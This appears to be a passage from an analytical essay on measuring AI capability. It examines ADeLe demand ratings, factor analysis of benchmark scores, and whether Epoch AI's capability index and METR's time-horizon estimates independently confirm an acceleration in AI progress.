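These studies all infer abilities from how scores vary across models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the questions instead. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the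 question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

In one classic puzzle, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the solver must say where she will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales, including knowledge of natural science. To measure a model's ability on that scale, the researchers use only the questions on which no other rating is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level of the natural science rating and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B's ability was 4.3, based on 3,785 questions. The calculation doesn't use other models' results.

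In the profiles of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative demands. Scores on a science exam that mixes facts with calculation could therefore track either size or reasoning training, depending on the mix, without reflecting a separate scientific ability.

The ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones.

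### Objections to factors, and to ratings

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis works for humans because their abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades building diverse tests. AI models change every few months, and an ability that every current model has, or lacks, can't produce a factor because it doesn't vary between them. The team blames changing models and narrow test batteries for the conflicting results of early studies, which found from one to three factors. It makes a similar complaint about the ECI, whose scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added.

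Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that doesn't vary among the models tested, and collecting more data on the same models doesn't change this. For example, nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand simple English, but no factor will represent that ability because all current models have it.

Other parts of the team's argument are weaker. Tests of office work, computer use and video had some of the largest weights on Burnham's second component, although the team describes his benchmarks as mostly reasoning and mathematics. Models can also have both one to three underlying capabilities and jagged abilities, despite the team's objection that these are inconsistent. A general factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves a quarter for strengths and weaknesses on particular tests.

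The ratings also need validation, and Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth for the levels. Five people who applied the scales agreed well with one another, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with their consensus. So people and GPT-4o interpret the scales similarly, but a model may still not use the ability that a scale names to answer a question. For example, it might use memory to answer a question rated 4 for logic. The rating for unusualness is meant to catch such cases, but it relies on a guess about what was in the training data.

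Good predictions are better evidence, though they don't show that there are 18 distinct abilities. A predictor that used only six of the ratings did about as well as one that used the full set. The ability scores also overlap, because a question rated 4 for both natural science and logic can count towards both scores.

Strong models' ability scores also depend heavily on an artificial point in the curve at level 20, where success is assumed to be zero. This point gets half the weight in the fit, so it has a large effect when few questions are hard enough for a model to fail. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models are much stronger. The first version also covers only text, so it can't show whether visual skill is separate.

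Researchers could use ratings to help build a battery with several tests of each ability at matched difficulty, which most current batteries lack, and then run a factor analysis on many models' scores. If questions rated as demanding spatial reasoning shared a residual factor, the ratings and the correlations would support each other. If they didn't, the rating scale might reflect how people see the questions more than how the models differ.

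## Does loading on the same factor let one measure validate another?

If two measures load on the same factor, one can support the other's ranking of models. Sharing a factor does much less to confirm how fast models are improving, which is usually what people want to show when they cite the ECI and the time horizon together.

### The argument and what it leaves out

The case for mutual confirmation runs roughly as follows:

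1. The ECI and the time horizon both load strongly on one factor.
2. That factor is general capability.
3. When both measures show faster progress, each therefore confirms the other.

The first premise has good support. Epoch AI notes in its FAQ that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. The second premise is an interpretation. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and intends it to capture a broad underlying capability, but a factor that reflected only developers' total resources would produce the same correlations.

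Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs another one: that nothing else pushed both measures up at the same time.

Psychologists have a stricter standard. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that validating a test requires evidence that it agrees with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and agrees less with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). They recommended measuring several abilities by several methods, since two tests can agree just because they share a method.

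Suppose somebody measures software and mathematics with both a time horizon and an ECI-style index, and finds these correlations:

| Pair of measures | What the pair has in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Software horizon and software index | ability | 0.85 |
| Software index and mathematics index | method | 0.90 |
| Software horizon and mathematics index | neither | 0.83 |

The software horizon agrees almost as well with the mathematics index as with the software index, so the 0.85, though high, is very little evidence that the two software measures share anything specific to software. METR has estimated horizons for mathematics, and Epoch AI publishes indices for both subjects, so researchers could start to fill in this table with real numbers.

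Release date is a useful comparison because it correlated at about 0.7 with the leading factor in Zhu's main analysis. If a new measure correlates with the ECI no more strongly than that, the agreement may reflect only that newer models are better.

### What a shared loading allows

Suppose two measures correlate with the factor at a and b. Their correlation with each other is

r = ab + q√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

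This is the formula used earlier for release date, with the factor in place of the date. q is the correlation between the parts of the two measures that the factor doesn't explain. Because q can be anything from −1 to 1, r must lie within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

| Correlation of each measure with the factor | Their correlation if they share nothing else | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1 |
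| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 to 1 |

Two measures that each correlate with the factor at 0.7 can therefore be uncorrelated with each other. The ordinary factor model predicts the middle column only because it assumes that q is zero.

The range can be wide for real benchmarks too. Epoch AI found that benchmarks in its correlation matrix had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, with individual values from 0.46 to 0.96. If all the scores came from the same models, the correlation between the benchmarks at the two extremes could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.69.

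A correlation near the top of the range also needs an explanation. If two measures correlate with the factor at 0.9 and with each other at 0.95, q is 0.74, so they share most of the variation that the factor doesn't explain. The shared part could reflect a real skill, such as programming, or a flaw in how both measures were built.

### From rankings to rates

A score is a loading times the factor, plus a remainder, so

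growth of the score = loading × growth of the factor + growth of the remainder

Suppose the factor grows by 1 unit a year and two measures both have a loading of 0.9. If the first measure's remainder stays flat, that measure grows by 0.9 a year. If developers train for the second measure's tasks and its remainder grows by 0.6 a year, that measure grows by 1.5 a year. The two measures might still rank the models in the same order.

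Two measures can be highly correlated and still disagree about how fast models are improving. Suppose five models released a year apart score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one measure and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on another. Progress is steady on the first measure, while scores double every year on the second, yet the rank correlation is 1 and the ordinary correlation is 0.93.

In a price index for AI services, Zhu found that removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.998). But it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

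Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* shows how far the ECI and the time horizon can differ in this respect. METR's time-horizon estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is 1.3 doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that is 6 or 7 points, about a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

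The scores don't show which scale is right. Lewis points out that in Ho and colleagues' data, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. He also found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks on the ECI. Ranks ignore the distances between scores and rise faster whenever companies release more models, so a 0.97 correlation with the ECI is no evidence that a measure gets the rate of progress right.

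### Four economic benchmarks, two verdicts

Zhu tested whether four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid or agentic work, measure anything that a general index doesn't. A test of the scores' structure and a test of prediction led to different conclusions.

The structural test used Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criterion. To pass, the four economic benchmarks all had to load at 0.40 or more on the same factor, and more strongly on it than on any other, after date adjustment. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole battery, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor and failed the test.

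The predictive test described earlier compared predictions from the average of the other 11 benchmarks with predictions from three factors. The last column shows how much using the factors reduced the squared error, with each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1. The loadings come from an exploratory version of the structural analysis, in which Zhu extracted three factors even though parallel analysis supported only one.

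| Benchmark | Main content | Loading on the agentic factor | Reduction in squared error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | professional tasks, judged in pairs | 0.84 | 0.026 (0.010 to 0.044) |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | tasks in a computer terminal | 1.01 | 0.028 (0.001 to 0.056) |
| τ³-Banking | banking workflows | 0.54 | 0.056 (0.008 to 0.103) |
| τ²-Bench | tasks that use software tools | 0.50 | 0.038 (−0.011 to 0.086) |
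| All four | | | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

The agentic factor is not purely economic. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu classed as scientific coding, loads on it at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, loads at 0.69. The loadings are also imprecise, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench.

The predictive gain is small but fairly reliable among linear methods, and was 0.038 when Zhu kept one row per base model. Decision-tree methods gave the opposite result, and the difference was much larger. Using three factors raised the squared error by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Those methods were less accurate to begin with, which favours the linear result, but Zhu's advance plan did not specify which method would decide the question.

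The two conclusions are compatible because benchmarks can share a little extra structure without sharing enough to form a factor. The extra structure also helped predict the other eight benchmarks, so it isn't specific to economic work. Zhu did not run a harder version of the test, which would leave out all four economic benchmarks at once so that they could not help predict one another.

A measure can load on whichever factor comes first in an analysis without having much to do with general ability. In Zhu's results, the plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, but the first of the three factors alone explained only 11%.

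Zhu proposes that anyone who builds a new benchmark run both tests:

1. Regress every benchmark on release date, fit factors that are allowed to correlate to what remains, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Predict the new benchmark from the others, using their average and then several factors. Estimate the factors without the models whose scores they will predict, and check whether they beat the average by a margin whose interval excludes zero. Use a linear method, and report tree methods beside it.

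Zhu interprets a benchmark that passes both tests as adding a new construct. If it passes only the second, it shares structure with the battery beyond what the general index captures. If it fails both, it measures the general progress trend again.

The last verdict can be wrong, because a benchmark that measures an ability no other benchmark requires would also fail both tests. Neither the average nor the factors could predict its scores. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs evidence from outside the battery. The accuracy of the average's predictions would help to distinguish it from a redundant benchmark, whose scores the average should predict well.

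Researchers could apply the same protocol to the time horizon, but METR's March 2026 analysis covered only 20 models, too few to estimate several factors with any confidence.

### Does the index contain the measure it confirms?

An index will correlate with a benchmark partly because it includes that benchmark. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, and says this is expected because the ECI uses those benchmarks as input.

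The size of the effect depends on how many scores the index combines. Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, Epoch AI's median, and the index is a simple average:

| Benchmarks in the average | Correlation with one of them | Correlation after removing that one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 41 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Epoch AI requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores, and a single benchmark can have a lot of influence when a model has only four. The overlap would hardly matter for a model with scores on all 41 of the ECI's benchmarks.

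The time horizon itself is probably not an input to the ECI. Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1, which rules out benchmarks with Elo ratings and should also rule out a horizon in minutes. But Epoch AI includes METR's horizons in its correlation matrix and describes the benchmarks there as inputs. A published list of the inputs to each version of the index would show whether the horizon is one of them.

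Overlap in content is harder to remove, because METR's suite and the ECI both include coding and agentic tasks. If developers put more effort into coding, both measures rise, even if models don't improve at anything else.

The measures overlap more directly in the study that found acceleration on three measures out of four. Two of those three, the ECI and a mathematics index, are different but far from independent. Epoch AI built the mathematics index partly from FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME, which are also inputs to the ECI. It also fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve to both measures and gave them the same two anchor models.

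### Forecasting time horizons from an index

If the ECI captures what the time horizon measures, it should predict a new model's horizon before METR measures it. Forecasters have tried this several times, with mixed results.

In December 2025, Epoch AI predicted the horizons of three new models from their ECI scores. According to Aigazine, an online magazine, the ECI explained 92% of the variance in METR's existing results. METR later published its own estimates:

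| Model | Forecast from the ECI | METR's first estimate on its larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 4.0 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |

The model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one. METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, and it attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise. A general increase in horizons could explain why two forecasts were too low, but not why the predicted order was wrong.

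Such errors can easily occur even with an R² of 0.92. Suppose the models used to calculate it had horizons spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 minutes to 5 hours, a range of about 6.2 doublings. The standard deviation would be 1.8 doublings. The 8% of unexplained variance would correspond to a typical error of half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, and about one forecast in 20 would miss by more than a factor of 2. Competing models released in the same season often differ by less than a factor of 2.

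Another forecast, from February 2026, depended heavily on a few scores. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's method, refitted it, and used a regression on eight recent models to convert capability into time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 came out far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. GPT-5.3-Codex had no published score on that test. The only newly reported benchmark the two models shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they scored 63% and 65%.

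Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many of the same benchmarks. Adding them made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, look harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although neither model had new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

METR's estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the extra data had made the predicted order less accurate. Developers choose which results to publish at launch, so a model's best benchmark can have an outsized effect on its predicted rank.

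*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used an index that Anthropic calculates with Epoch AI's method, adding benchmarks of its own. The fit was even closer, with an R² above 0.99 for the logarithm of the 50% horizon. It implied a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's suite could not test either figure, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The post also predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, which was short enough to test. METR's estimate for an early version was 3 hours 6 minutes.

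Some of these misses may come from errors in METR's estimates rather than in the index. METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. Noise in the human completion times may also have inflated the 11 hour 59 minute estimate by a third or more.

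However, errors that affect every model don't account for a wrong ranking. METR (2026) explains in its January note that models' results are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The three or four misses show that a very high R² across several years is weak evidence that the ECI can rank current models by horizon, though they are too few to show that it is useless for this.

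### One artefact behind both accelerations?

The most serious objection to using the ECI and the time horizon to confirm each other is that the speed-up in 2024 may come from a change in the tests. Lewis argues that both measures moved towards reasoning tasks at about the time reasoning models arrived.

A simplified index shows how this could happen. Suppose reasoning scores always grow by 3 units a year and other scores by 1. If reasoning tests make up 20% of the index, it grows by 1.4 units a year. If new benchmarks raise that share to 60%, the index grows by 2.2 units a year, which is 57% faster, even though no ability is growing faster than before.

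Lewis found that benchmarks in the ECI released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. If the scale shifted towards those skills, the fit could register that shift as a gain in capability.

METR's suite is similarly divided. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 95% to 98%, its score on single actions rises by 3 percentage points, while its success rate on a 20-action task rises from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration once models moved on to the longer tasks. Lewis finds that the trend in total scores bends near that point.

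He also cites an odd result from METR's March note. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes on short tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis takes this as a sign that one curve does not suit both kinds of task.

Lewis says his own case is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might separate models better, in which case the ECI's method would handle them correctly. Old or very hard benchmarks might also appear to have shallow slopes because most current models score near the maximum or minimum.

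The ECI and the time horizon agree less about the acceleration than people often suggest. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon's doubling time should have fallen from 7.5 months to 4. Epoch AI did find a 40% acceleration in the horizon, which it dated six months later, but that would have reduced the doubling time only to about 5.4 months.

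The early ECI data are also weak, and Epoch AI advises caution about estimates from before 2023. It gives GPT-3.5 an ECI of 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. From GPT-3.5's release in March 2022 to the release of GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version, the ECI rose by about 4 points a year. If GPT-3.5's true ECI were 104, the rise would be 11 points a year, and the later speed-up would look much smaller.

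The best reply to Lewis combines evidence from Epoch AI and METR. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later models. On the three measures that accelerated, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The findings held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases, so a faster release schedule does not explain them. METR also found that leaving out the short software actions changed its horizon estimates by less than 10%. If that is also true of the models from 2023 and 2024, the join between those short tasks and the rest of METR's suite can't explain much of the acceleration in its horizon estimates.

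Accurate predictions of later models' scores do not answer the objection on their own, because those scores are on the same scale and would share any distortion in it. Comparing models from the same family is more persuasive. In three of the four pairs compared earlier, the reasoning model scored about 6 ECI points higher than a non-reasoning one released at most four months before, which left little time for the benchmarks to change. Reasoning training does raise scores on the ECI's mix of tasks, but it is unclear how much it would raise them on a different mix.

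Progress accelerated on every measure in Epoch AI's study except WeirdML, and both sides can explain the exception. Lewis treats WeirdML as a rough control, since it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools, and adds that only about a year of data predates reasoning models. But if the training explanation is right, the acceleration is real mainly where developers have targeted it, and premise 2 is still doubtful.

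### What independent confirmation needs

Agreement between two measures would be much stronger evidence about the pace of AI progress under these conditions:

- The measures share no benchmarks and as little subject matter as possible. An ECI without coding or agentic tests would be a better check on the time horizon than the current one.
- Old and new models take the same tasks throughout the period. The tasks have to range from very easy to very hard, or the oldest models will all score near zero and the newest near the maximum.
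- Some of the tasks are private, and some need human judgment to mark, so that developers can't easily train for them.
- Progress on both measures speeds up or slows down at the same times and by matching amounts.
- Forecasters publish predictions for models of similar age before anyone measures them, and the predictions beat a simple guess from release date.
- At least one measure has units that mean something outside the test. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because a dollar is worth the same whatever curve an analyst fits, though economic effects arrive late and depend on much more than capability.

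Some of this can be checked without new tests. Epoch AI could refit the ECI without coding and agentic benchmarks and see whether growth still accelerates in 2024. METR could let the slope of its curve differ between short actions and long tasks, then re-estimate the trend. In its March note, METR listed slopes that vary by task as one of the reasonable changes it had not yet tried.
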